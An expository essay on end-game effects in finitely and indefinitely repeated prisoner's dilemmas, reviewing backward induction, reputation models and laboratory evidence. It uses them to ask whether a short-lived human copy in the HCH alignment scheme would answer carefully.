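# End-game effects: cooperation, effort and honesty when no future interaction remains

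## Repeated games, and a human copy that answers one question

People often cooperate less and put in less effort once they know that their dealings with someone are about to end. Economists call this an end-game effect and have looked for it in laboratory games and in employment. A stranger version of this problem comes up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Suppose a copy of a person wakes up with all of that person's memories and answers one question in writing, and the operator then deletes the copy. If nobody can later reward the copy for a good answer or penalize it for a careless one, does it still have reason to answer carefully and honestly?

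The case comes from HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he could consult the machine too. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as a precise way to specify a person's judgment at its best, and he acknowledged that it had many problems. A real system could only approximate HCH, for instance with a model trained to predict what Hugh would say.

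HCH is useful only if the copies do their work properly. Suppose Hugh is asked whether a mathematical conjecture holds. He cannot prove it alone, but he sees that he could with three lemmas, so he asks three copies for one lemma each, and each copy splits its lemma into three smaller ones for three further copies. That makes thirteen Hughs, each of whom sees only his own piece. A copy at the bottom who guesses, or who reports a proof he never checked, passes an unreliable answer to a copy who will build on it. If each of the thirteen were careful 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be careful in only about half of the attempts. Independence is a generous assumption, because the copies are the same man in much the same position. If a short life gives one of them a reason to slack, it probably gives the others the same reason, including any copy whose job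 is to check.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study the conflict between helping and shirking with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

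In the standard notation, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Ann therefore does better by defecting whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. So two players who care only about their own points end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

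Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this trap. Theorists usually add the condition that R exceeds the average of T and S (here, 3 versus 2.5), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

Answering somebody else's question loosely fits this structure, since a careful answer takes effort from the person who gives it and benefits the person who asked. But the copy acts after the asker has acted, and it is not obvious what a copy with an hour to live would do with the effort it saved.

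### Single, fixed and indefinite play

Ann and Ben may play the game in the table once, which is single play, or many times, which makes it the stage game of a repeated game. In fixed play, both players know the number of rounds in advance. In indefinite play, they know only the continuation probability, which is the chance that another round follows the current one, so no round is certain to be the last. With a continuation probability of δ, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so a probability of 3/4 gives an average of four rounds.

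In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, the economist Dal Bó had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money. They played anonymously through computer terminals, and no one met the same partner in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a subject rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with a continuation probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the games had one, two or four rounds, and everyone knew which. Dal Bó chose these lengths to match the average lengths of the games decided by die. A game with a continuation probability of 3/4 lasts four rounds on average, but only subjects in the fixed four-round game knew which round would be the last.

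Simple arithmetic shows why the end should matter. Suppose Ben will cooperate until Ann defects and will then defect for good. If Ann defects now, she gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points (1 instead of 3) in every later round. If enough rounds are likely to follow, she can expect to lose more than she gains. In a round that she knows is the last, she gains the 2 points and loses nothing. Theorists reason from that round back to the start, a method called backward induction, and conclude that selfish players in fixed play will never cooperate.

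### Reputation, reciprocity, and reasons that need no partner

Real people have more than one reason to behave well, and a known end does not affect all of them equally. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, illustrates this with an example of bad behaviour. Paul, a senior executive, has worked for a company for over ten years when business turns bad and his boss, Marsha, fires him. On his last day he destroys vital documents, and he goes on sabotaging the company's computer files until someone catches him six months later. He earns nothing by it and risks prosecution.

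Paul may be thinking of his reputation. How people treat him in future will depend on what he does now, and he may want them to know that he retaliates when mistreated. Sobel calls this instrumental reciprocity: a selfish person returns kindness or injury because doing so benefits him in the long run. Since Paul's job is gone, the benefit has to come from other people, such as friends or future employers, and they have to learn that he was the saboteur. This explanation also implies that Paul would be less inclined to retaliate if he were older and had less of his career left.

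Paul may instead be returning the treatment he received from Marsha, which Sobel calls intrinsic reciprocity. He accepts a loss to do so, whether or not anything comes of it later. His response should then depend on whether Marsha had any choice about firing him and how much goodwill she had built up over the ten years, but not on his age. She can do little about this motive once he has left, so she has to treat him well while he is there.

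Some reasons for behaving well or badly also don't depend on what a partner has done or will do. Sobel allows that Paul might value his own sense of honour, or simply enjoy sabotage. A person may also behave well because they care how the work turns out, wish other people well, or dislike telling lies. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, use this difference to distinguish altruism, which is unconditional kindness, from reciprocity, which is a response in kind.

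These motives can produce the same act, so they are hard to tell apart. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) separates them with a veto game. In each period a computer draws a payoff for each of two players. The two payoffs add up to more than zero, but one of them may be a loss. If either player vetoes the draw, both get nothing, so a player who accepts a loss is doing the other a favour.

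Suppose that in one draw Ann would lose 20 points and Ben would gain 60. If Ann is an altruist who values a point of Ben's at half a point of her own, she accepts regardless of what Ben did before, because −20 + 0.5 × 60 = 10. If she is a reciprocator, she accepts a loss for his benefit more readily the higher the score of his past decisions. Cabral and colleagues calculate that score by adding up a figure for each loss he faced: accepting a loss of 60 counts as +0.60, and vetoing it counts as −0.40. If she cares only about her own future gains, she accepts losses up to some limit, however much Ben stands to gain, as long as he keeps to the same bargain. That limit rises with the weight of the future and is zero when there is no future, so she then vetoes every loss.

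The experimenters announced the last period when it arrived in two of their four treatments, so they could see who stopped doing favours. They used the subjects' choices to class 74.2 percent of the 132 subjects as strictly selfish, 19.2 percent as having some altruistic or similar concern for the other player, and 3.7 percent as taking past kindness into account. The journal version by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) keeps the main conclusion, that people mostly did favours to get favours back, but adds that past kindness affected behaviour in a subtler way.

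That 3.7 percent seems at odds with the figures in Fehr and Gächter, who report that between 40 and 66 percent of subjects make reciprocal choices in games played once, and that 20 to 30 percent behave completely selfishly. In the trust game, a typical example, one player sends some of her money to another, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much, if any, to return. Many receivers return something, and they tend to return more when they have received more.

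Part of the gap must come from the tasks. A trust game involves one plain favour and one chance to repay it, whereas a player in the veto game has to infer the other's kindness from a series of vetoes and acceptances, some of them uninformative. Cabral and colleagues suggest that subjects may also bring habits from lasting relationships into the laboratory, where the relationship does not last. If they are right, some of what passes for reciprocity in games played once is concern for reputation in a setting where reputation has no use. That would perhaps make it less admirable, but it would still be good conduct without a future reward, and a copy with human habits would presumably have this one too.

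A known end completely removes reputation as a reason to behave well if the person will have no further dealings with anyone. Paul lost one employer but still had other people to impress, whereas the copy has no next employer. The end of a relationship doesn't cancel a favour already received or remove a dislike of lying, so a person can still want to return the favour and be honest in the last hour.

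### A one-shot game and a last round

Neither a one-shot game between strangers nor the last round of a repeated game has any future interaction, but players in the last round have a history. Someone who cares only about payoffs has no reason to treat the two situations differently, because the payoff table is the same in both. A reciprocator does have a reason, because they may have a favor to return or a grudge to settle in the last round. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, compared one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with finitely repeated ones to test altruism and reputation building as explanations of cooperation. Altruists have the same motive in both kinds of game, whereas a reputation is useful only if more rounds follow.

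In Dal Bó's experiment, subjects cooperated almost as rarely in the last round of four-round games (10.6 percent of choices) as in one-shot games (about 9 to 10 percent). In the fourth round of indefinite games, where a fifth might follow, the rate was 34.6 percent. These figures exclude the first three games under each arrangement, when subjects were still learning.

A shared past may still matter. Before the last round of the four-round games, subjects had played only three rounds with an anonymous stranger. They cooperated in only 19 percent of third-round choices, so most reached the last round with no recent kindness to repay. Partners also chose simultaneously, so someone willing to return cooperation could have defected merely because she expected her partner to defect.

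Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, designed an experiment to avoid that ambiguity. One player moves first. The other says in advance what she will do in each of four cases, depending on whether the first mover cooperates or defects and whether the round is the last, so she never has to guess either. If she repays cooperation in every round, including the last, Reuben and Suetens call her strategy strong reciprocity. If she repays it until the last round and then defects, they call it reputation building. They call cooperation strategic if it depends wholly on future rounds, and non-strategic if it persists when the player knows there will be none.

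The copy is in a similar position to that second mover. Whatever the asker has done for the copy or to it is already in the past when the question arrives, so the copy need not guess how the asker will behave. It acts only once, as in a one-shot game, but it remembers earlier dealings with the asker, as a player in a last round does. If the asker is an old friend of the original person, or has employed them for ten years, the copy remembers how the asker treated that person, good or bad, and knows that this exchange is the final one. Its case is therefore closer to the experiments on last rounds than to the experiments on strangers, although few last-round experiments give the players anything like ten years together.

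In HCH, most copies of Hugh get their question from another copy they have never dealt with. The two share memories, but no history of favours between them. A copy might feel loyal to someone who remembers the same childhood, or might feel no obligation to him. Economists define reciprocity as a response to how another person has behaved, so that definition doesn't determine which he would feel.

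Some versions of the scheme let a copy reply more than once. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by the research organisation Ought of ways to build a strong reasoner out of many calls to a weaker one, includes an arrangement in which the asker can send the same copy as many follow-up messages as she likes. A copy that cannot tell whether another message is coming has some reason to protect its reputation, because a careless first reply may lose it the asker's trust in the next exchange. The asker can also return to an earlier saved state of the copy and continue from there, in which case the copy remembers nothing that came after that state. Once a copy knows that no follow-up is coming, it is in a last round again, and if it answers well it must do so for some reason other than what the asker might do next.

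## Why a known last round removes the reason to cooperate

Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma from the table above ten times. If they cooperate throughout, each earns 30 points. According to the standard argument, they will instead defect in every round and earn 10 each. The argument needs four assumptions:

1. Ann and Ben each care only about their own total of points.
2. Both know that the game ends after round ten, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. Game theorists then say that the length is common knowledge.
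3. Both always choose what is best for themselves, and this too is common knowledge.
4. The stage game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that pair is mutual defection.

### Ten rounds, worked backward

Nothing Ann does in round ten can affect a later round, and she already has her points from the first nine. Only the payoffs in the table matter to her now, and defecting earns her more points whichever choice Ben makes. She therefore defects whatever has happened so far, and so does he.

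In round nine, they both know that each will get exactly 1 point in round ten regardless of what they do now, so Ann can add 1 to every number in the table and choose from the result.

| | Ben cooperates in round nine | Ben defects in round nine |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates in round nine** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Ann defects in round nine** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting still earns her 1 or 2 points more than cooperating, depending on what Ben does. Ben can't change this by promising to reward her in round ten if she cooperates now, or by threatening to punish her if she doesn't, because he will defect in round ten whatever she does.

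The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If both players will defect in the last *k* rounds whatever happens, then the payoffs in the round before those are the original table with *k* added to every number, so they defect there too. Repeating this step nine times extends the result from round ten back to round one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that this makes constant defection the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans that remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach. A Nash equilibrium only requires the plans to be best replies along the course the game actually takes, but *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game also has both players defecting in every round. Suppose some equilibrium did include cooperation, and that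 Ann cooperates in the last round in which anyone does. Both players defect in every later round, and she gets 1 point each time. If she had defected from that round on, she would have gained at least a point immediately, and Ben could not have treated her any worse afterwards because he was already going to defect. Her plan was therefore not a best reply.

Defecting in an early round depends on far more assumptions than defecting in the last one. To defect in round ten, Ann needs only to be selfish and to know that no round follows. In round nine she also has to be sure that Ben will be rational in round ten. In round eight she has to be sure that Ben will be sure of her rationality, and by round one she needs nine layers of such beliefs. A copy that answers one question before the operator deletes it is in the same position as Ann in round ten. Doubts about each other's rationality may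 explain why two people cooperate in round three, but they don't give a selfish copy any reason to be careful.

### When no round is certain to be the last

In indefinite play the argument has no round to start from. Suppose that the continuation probability is δ and that Ben cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, a strategy called grim trigger. By defecting now, Ann gains T − R at once and loses R − P in every later round. On average δ/(1 − δ) more rounds will follow, so cooperating is at least as good for her if

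(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Ann and Ben's payoffs, the threshold continuation probability is 2/4, or 0.5. Two selfish players can sustain cooperation in a game with that probability, which lasts two rounds on average, but not in a game they know will last exactly two rounds, or even exactly two thousand.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium above the threshold, so the condition only shows that cooperation is possible. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers. In their seventh game, 49 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when the payoffs and continuation probability made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent when they did not. The first figure may not be higher partly because the threshold assumes Ann is sure that Ben will play grim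 trigger. If she thinks he is equally likely to always defect, she needs a continuation probability of 0.6.

The argument against cooperating still applies when the players don't know which round will be last, as long as they know an upper limit on the number of rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from work by Kavka and Carroll. Suppose an asker may send a copy up to twenty messages but may stop sooner without warning. If the twentieth arrives, both know it is the last, and a selfish copy answers it carelessly. The nineteenth answer then can't affect how the twentieth goes, so the copy has no selfish reason to take care over that one either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier answer. The reasoning can also start before the twentieth message, at the point where another message has become too unlikely to be worth preparing for.

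The Encyclopedia casts doubt on whether real people could reason this way. A shopkeeper and a customer can easily work out that they will never complete a trillion transactions. But for cooperation to start unravelling, they would have to agree on the exact day when the next visit becomes too unlikely to matter, and each would have to know that the other had made the same calculation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* gives this doubt some mathematical support by proving that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. So two people who are nearly sure when their dealings will end may still have a selfish reason to behave well.

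### Whether anyone reasons this way

The economist Reinhard Selten challenged the assumption about rationality in 1978 with a story about a chain store that has a branch in each of twenty towns. A rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can either start a price war or share the market, and the price war costs it more. Most people feel that the chain should fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest.

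*Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out how backward induction leads to the opposite advice. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares, and the rival enters because it expects this. In the nineteenth town a reputation for fighting is useless, because everyone knows the chain will share in the twentieth. It therefore shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every town back to the first. Selten accepted that the reasoning was valid but still expected well-informed players to ignore it. He thought a person can understand the rational solution and act on something else.

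Robert Rosenthal replied in 1981 that players should treat such a game as a decision under uncertainty. Each should assign a probability to everything that others might do later and work backward from those probabilities. In round nine, for example, Ann loses at most 2 points by cooperating. Since she will defect in round ten, Ben's cooperation there would give her 5 points instead of 1. So she should cooperate in round nine if she thinks that doing so raises the chance of his cooperating in round ten by at least 50 percentage points. Under the standard assumptions she has to put that increase at zero, but someone with experience of how other people behave might well put it higher.

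The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces another objection to Rabinowicz and other philosophers. If Ann and Ben have cooperated for eight rounds, the argument requires Ann to remain certain in round nine that Ben is the kind of rational player who always defects. If she would instead begin to doubt it, Ben can gain by giving her grounds for doubt, so it may be rational for him to act irrationally. Some philosophers conclude that the argument's assumptions are self-defeating.

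I think that conclusion is too strong for the weaker, Nash version of the proof, which says nothing about how players react to surprises. 

That version instead requires each player to anticipate the other's plan correctly. Strangers can hardly do this, but they may learn to with experience. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) observe that if Ann expects Ben to start defecting in round five, her best reply is to start in round four. Players who learn this from one game to the next can start defecting earlier and earlier until cooperation disappears, without thinking through nine layers of knowledge.

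### More than one equilibrium, and shared interests

The proof also depends on the last round having only one equilibrium. Ann and Ben's game could have a third option, quarrelling. If both quarrel, each loses 2 points, and if only one does, each loses 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual quarrelling, because a player who switches to another option alone loses 3 points instead of 2.

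Suppose they play this game twice and plan to cooperate in round one. In round two, they will both defect if both cooperated, and both quarrel if either didn't. Ann gets 3 + 1 = 4 points by following the plan, but only 5 − 2 = 3 if she defects in round one. The threat to quarrel is credible because neither player can gain by being the only one to avoid it. Selfish players can therefore cooperate in a game even when both know when it will end.

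Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general result of this kind. Under weak conditions, if the game is long enough, players can come as close as they like to any average payoff that the stage game allows and that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, identified exactly which stage games permit this. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma does not, because it has only one equilibrium. Even with quarrelling added, nobody cooperates in round two, where the players' reward is mutual defection, which is only better than a quarrel.

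Cooperation can survive the last round if the players' interests coincide. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A selfish hunter who expects his partner to hunt the stag prefers to join him on the last day as much as on the first, so knowing which day is last gives him no reason to stop cooperating. He has to be at least 75 percent sure that his partner will hunt the stag, or the hare is the better choice.

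Hugh's thirteen copies may be in a similar position. Suppose each wants the conjecture settled correctly, but a careful lemma is useful only if the other twelve copies are careful too. If each of the others is careful 95 percent of the time, as before, a copy's own care is useful about 54 percent of the time. Being careful is then worth the effort only if a correct answer matters to the copy nearly twice as much as the effort does.

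Concern for the other player can have the same effect. Suppose Ann counts each of Ben's points as a fraction *w* of one of her own. If he cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if *w* is at least two thirds. If he defects, a quarter is enough. So if *w* is two thirds, she cooperates in every round, including the last, whatever he does. If *w* is one half, the weight used for the altruist in the veto game, she still defects when he cooperates. These thresholds depend on the payoffs. If a careful answer takes the copy an hour of tedious work and saves the asker a month of wasted work, a much weaker concern for the asker is enough.

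### A partner who might be a reciprocator

Even if Ann is selfish, she may benefit from appearing unselfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that one player, here Ben, sees a small chance that the other, Ann, can only play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move in each later round.

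If Ann is selfish, her first departure from tit-for-tat reveals this to Ben, and the usual unravelling then leads both to defect in every remaining round. While many rounds remain, she would lose far more from this than the 2 points she can gain from one defection, so she plays as a real reciprocator would. Ben is selfish too, but he does well by cooperating with someone who reciprocates. Towards the end, her reputation loses its value and cooperation breaks down.

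Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds with any defection. The limit depends on the size of Ben's doubt, not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a 10 percent chance that Ann is a tit-for-tat player, the proof guarantees her cooperation only while more than 62 rounds remain. That covers the first 938 rounds of a thousand-round game and none of a ten-round game. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are not tight, and mention a case in which defection should appear only in the last round.

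Ann and Ben can cooperate even if Ben knows that Ann is selfish, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She then plays tit-for-tat hoping to deceive him, and he acts deceived because he benefits from cooperating too.

A simplified case without bluffing shows how little doubt can be enough in a short game. Ben plays tit-for-tat with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. Ann, who is selfish, considers two plans for ten rounds. She can defect throughout, or cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, switching to defection earlier if Ben defects. Her total points are as follows.

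| | Ben plays tit-for-tat | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates until the last round** | 32 | 9 |
| **Ann always defects** | 14 | 10 |

If she cooperates, she could gain 18 points or lose 1. In a game of H rounds, the possible gain is 2(H − 1) and the possible loss is still 1, so cooperating until the last round is at least as good if *q* ≥ 1/(2H − 1). This threshold is 1/3 for two rounds and 1/19, or about 5 percent, for ten.

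This compares only two plans, and in a game of three or more rounds a cunning Ann has a better one if *q* is below one half. She defects in round one to see what Ben does. If he cooperated, she cooperates in round two while he retaliates, and both then cooperate until she defects in the last round. This plan fails against a grim-trigger partner, who never cooperates again after a defection, so 1/(2H − 1) is the exact threshold in that case.

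Ann does not cooperate in round ten in any of these plans. Even if she is certain that Ben is a reciprocator, she would rather defect for 5 points than cooperate for 3.

Kreps and colleagues also consider another kind of good partner, one who enjoys cooperating as long as the other person cooperates too. With this kind of partner, a small doubt about whether one player is selfish is not enough to sustain cooperation. If everyone knows that Ann is selfish, Ben expects her to defect in the last round, so he will defect then too, even if he is the friendly kind, and cooperation unravels from there. If each player thinks the other might be the friendly kind, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also defect throughout, because each cooperates only if they expect the other to.

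### How much trust cooperation takes

Embrey and colleagues use a similar threshold to compare games with different payoffs. They rescale the points so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. On this scale, *g* is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, (T − R)/(R − P), and *l* is the loss from cooperating with a defector, (P − S)/(R − P). In Ann and Ben's game, *g* is 1 and *l* is 0.5.

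Suppose Ben plays grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. Over H rounds, grim trigger earns Ann *p*H − (1 − *p*)*l* on average, and always defecting earns her *p*(1 + *g*). The two are equal when

*p* = *l* / ((H − 1) + *l* − *g*).

Below this value she does better by always defecting. For Ann and Ben's ten rounds the value is 1/17, slightly more than the 1/19 of the simplified case, because a grim-trigger player also cooperates in round ten and forgoes the last-round gain. As Embrey and colleagues acknowledge, the measure therefore doesn't describe the best a selfish player could do.

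In their experiment, the easy game had *g* = 1 and *l* = 1.42, and the hard game had *g* = 2.5 and *l* = 2.83. For eight rounds of the easy game, the formula gives about 0.19, so a player who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her partner is conditionally cooperative has reason to cooperate. For four rounds of the hard game, it gives about 0.85. More rounds lower the figure because players can benefit from mutual cooperation for longer, while a defector can still exploit a grim-trigger player only once.

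Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating would require equal trust in eight rounds of the hard game and four rounds of the easy one, although the parameters they report give slightly different values, 0.39 and 0.42. Subjects cooperated in the first round about equally often in both games, even though one was twice as long. This counts against the common belief among researchers that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds.

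### Players who cannot single out the last round

Some theorists have changed the definition of a solution instead of the game. In *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, Ismail (2023) has each player maximise the least he could end up with if the other profits by departing from the plan. In a hundred rounds with the payoffs used here, two tit-for-tat players meet this criterion. If one of them defects in the last round, the other has already collected 297 points, compared with 100 for constant defection. But in a game played once, the criterion leads to defection, as ordinary theory does.

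Mehmet Mars Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, gets cooperation in every round, the last included, from selfish players. In what he calls a simple Nash equilibrium, a player cannot make a separate plan for each round. She chooses a single probability of following grim trigger, and in each round a fresh draw with that probability determines whether she follows it or does the opposite. Both players following it with certainty is an equilibrium if and only if

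(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

The condition compares what Ann gains and loses from a small chance of slipping in each round. Her first slip gains her T − R, but she then loses R − P in every later round. Because the chance is small, the first slip is about equally likely to come in any round, so on average (H − 1)/2 rounds follow it. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, the condition holds for any game of three or more rounds.

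An ordinary selfish player would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Under Seven's definition, a player can't do this, because Ann can defect more often in round ten only if she also defects more often in round one. For calculating players, this assumes the problem doesn't arise, but it may fit a person whose carefulness is a fixed habit. Whether it fits the copy depends on whether someone who has been careful for forty years can stop for the last hour.

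## What people do in the last rounds of laboratory games

In laboratory games of eight or ten rounds, most people learn to cooperate for most of the game and then defect shortly before the end. By backward induction, selfish players should defect from the start. For a long time, experiments gave conflicting results about the effect of further practice. In some, the first defection came earlier from one game to the next, as if people were slowly learning to reason backward from the last round, while in others it came later.

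### Twenty-five games of ten rounds

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a round and mutual defection 10. A player who defected on a cooperator got 145, and the cooperator lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices by intercom and wrote down a reason for each one. They believed they would face a new partner in every game, but each played against the same five people throughout.

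At first, few pairs cooperated at all. Selten and Stoecker counted the pairs who cooperated for at least four rounds in a row and, once one of them defected, never cooperated again. Only 3 of 18 pairs did this in the first game, but 16 of 18 did in the thirteenth, and 89 of 90 did over the last five games. The students had to learn to cooperate before they could discover the advantage of stopping first. Selten and Stoecker saw this as evidence against the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts that even beginners will show the whole pattern.

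Once cooperation was common, the students planned to end it earlier and earlier. On average, they planned to defect in round 9.2 in the thirteenth game and round 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, with a plan never to defect counted as round 11. The average differed a good deal between groups, and by the last game it was 5.5 in one group of six and 9.0 in another.

These averages are based partly on inferred plans. A student's choices revealed when she planned to defect only if she defected before her partner or in the same round. In 198 of 621 cases the partner defected first, and Selten and Stoecker had to take the plan from her written reasons or estimate it from her expectations and earlier behaviour. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, add that the average leaves out pairs who never established cooperation. It therefore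 covered different students from game to game, and might have fallen without anyone defecting earlier. This can't fully explain the fall, because in four of the six groups every pair was included from the thirteenth game on, and the average still fell in all four, by between 1.2 and 2.1 rounds.

Selten and Stoecker explained the trend with a simple learning rule. A student whose partner defected before she had planned to will sometimes plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. If she defected first, she will sometimes wait one round longer, since her partner might have gone on cooperating. In a small group that follows this rule exactly, cooperation eventually disappears, but this could take a very long time, and an occasional change in the wrong direction might prevent it. The rule does not capture the reasoning of three students, who always intended to cooperate through round ten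 and wrote that they did so on principle.

### Why practice seemed to work both ways

In 1993, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. One group of subjects played twenty games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. Two other groups did the same but knew that their partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a probability of 50 percent for one group and 0.1 percent for the other. A fourth group played 200 one-shot games. People cooperated most when the probability of a computer partner was 50 percent and least in the one-shot games, as the theory predicts. But people were still cooperating at the end of the 200 one-shot games, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic in some way.

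In Andreoni and Miller's twenty ordinary ten-round games, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. This looks like the opposite of what happened to Selten and Stoecker's students. Both studies used ten-round games with similar payoffs, so the payoffs can hardly explain the difference. On the scale introduced earlier, where *g* is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and *l* the loss from cooperating with a defector, Selten and Stoecker's game had *g* = 1.7 and *l* = 1.2, and Andreoni and Miller's had *g* = 1.67 and *l* = 1.33.

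Andreoni and Miller's average included every pair, even those in which somebody defected in round one, while Selten and Stoecker's included only pairs who had established cooperation. Suppose that in an early game half of the pairs defect at once and the other half cooperate until someone defects in round eight. The first defection then comes in round 4.5 on average. If in a later game only a tenth of the pairs defect at once and the rest cooperate until someone defects in round six, the average rises to 5.5, even though cooperation, where it occurs, ends two rounds sooner.

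Embrey and colleagues found that real subjects behave much like this. They reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's. They also ran a new experiment at New York University with the easy and hard payoffs described above, in which each subject played only one version of the game, with four or eight rounds, 20 or 30 times with changing partners.

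With practice, subjects came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of six cooperates for the first five rounds and then defects, but if either player defects sooner, she defects for the rest of the game. Beginners often defected early for no apparent reason, or went back to cooperating after a defection. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 57 percent in the first game to 89 percent in the last, and in Andreoni and Miller's data it rose from 29 to 79 percent.

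The average first defection came later as the stray early defections disappeared, but the thresholds moved earlier. Among pairs in the easy eight-round game whose cooperation lasted past round one, the most common round for it to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first and last rounds of each version.

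| | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy, eight rounds** | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| **Easy, four rounds** | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| **Hard, eight rounds** | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| **Hard, four rounds** | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Almost all experienced subjects defected in the last round, whichever version they played, so the size of the end-game effect depended mainly on how much they had cooperated earlier. The cooperation rate fell by 85 percentage points between the first and last rounds of the easy eight-round game, compared with only 16 in the hard four-round game.

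The earlier experiments show how much of this comes from experience. They covered eleven combinations of payoffs and game length. In the first game that subjects played under each combination, 10 to 37 percent cooperated in the last round. In their last game, 12 percent or less did so in nine of the eleven combinations. The other two, at 23 and 27 percent, had the smallest gains from defecting, which suggests that some people will cooperate to the end if they give up little by doing so. But only 30 people played under each of those two combinations, and the 27 percent comes from subjects who played only two games.

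A copy that answers one question faces its end only once, so the figures for beginners may predict its behaviour better than those for people on their thirtieth game. They could still overstate how much it would cooperate. Some beginners probably cooperated in the last round because they did not yet understand the game, and a copy that knows exactly what is about to happen would not make that mistake.

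### How far back defection spreads

Thirty games were too few to show whether cooperation would disappear altogether, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated a thousand games. In the model, people form beliefs about their partners' strategies and revise them after every game. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even after long experience. But by the thousandth game, 20 percent of the simulated players cooperated in round four, 9 percent in round five and 1 percent in round eight. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

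The payoffs explain most of this difference. When Embrey and colleagues gave the hard payoffs to the simulated players from the easy eight-round game, cooperation dropped below 10 percent in under fifty games. With the easy payoffs, the most profitable plan was to start defecting in round seven or eight in the first game, and in round five or six by the last game of the session. Starting in a slightly worse round reduced earnings only slightly, so people had only a weak reason to change. With the hard payoffs and eight rounds, defecting throughout was the most profitable plan from the first game on.

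People also seem to reason only a step or so ahead. The appendix by Embrey and colleagues describes an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two discussed each move. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but they did not consider that their opponents might be doing the same. This reasoning is enough to move defection gradually earlier, but falls far short of the nine layers of mutual knowledge that the full argument needs in a ten-round game.

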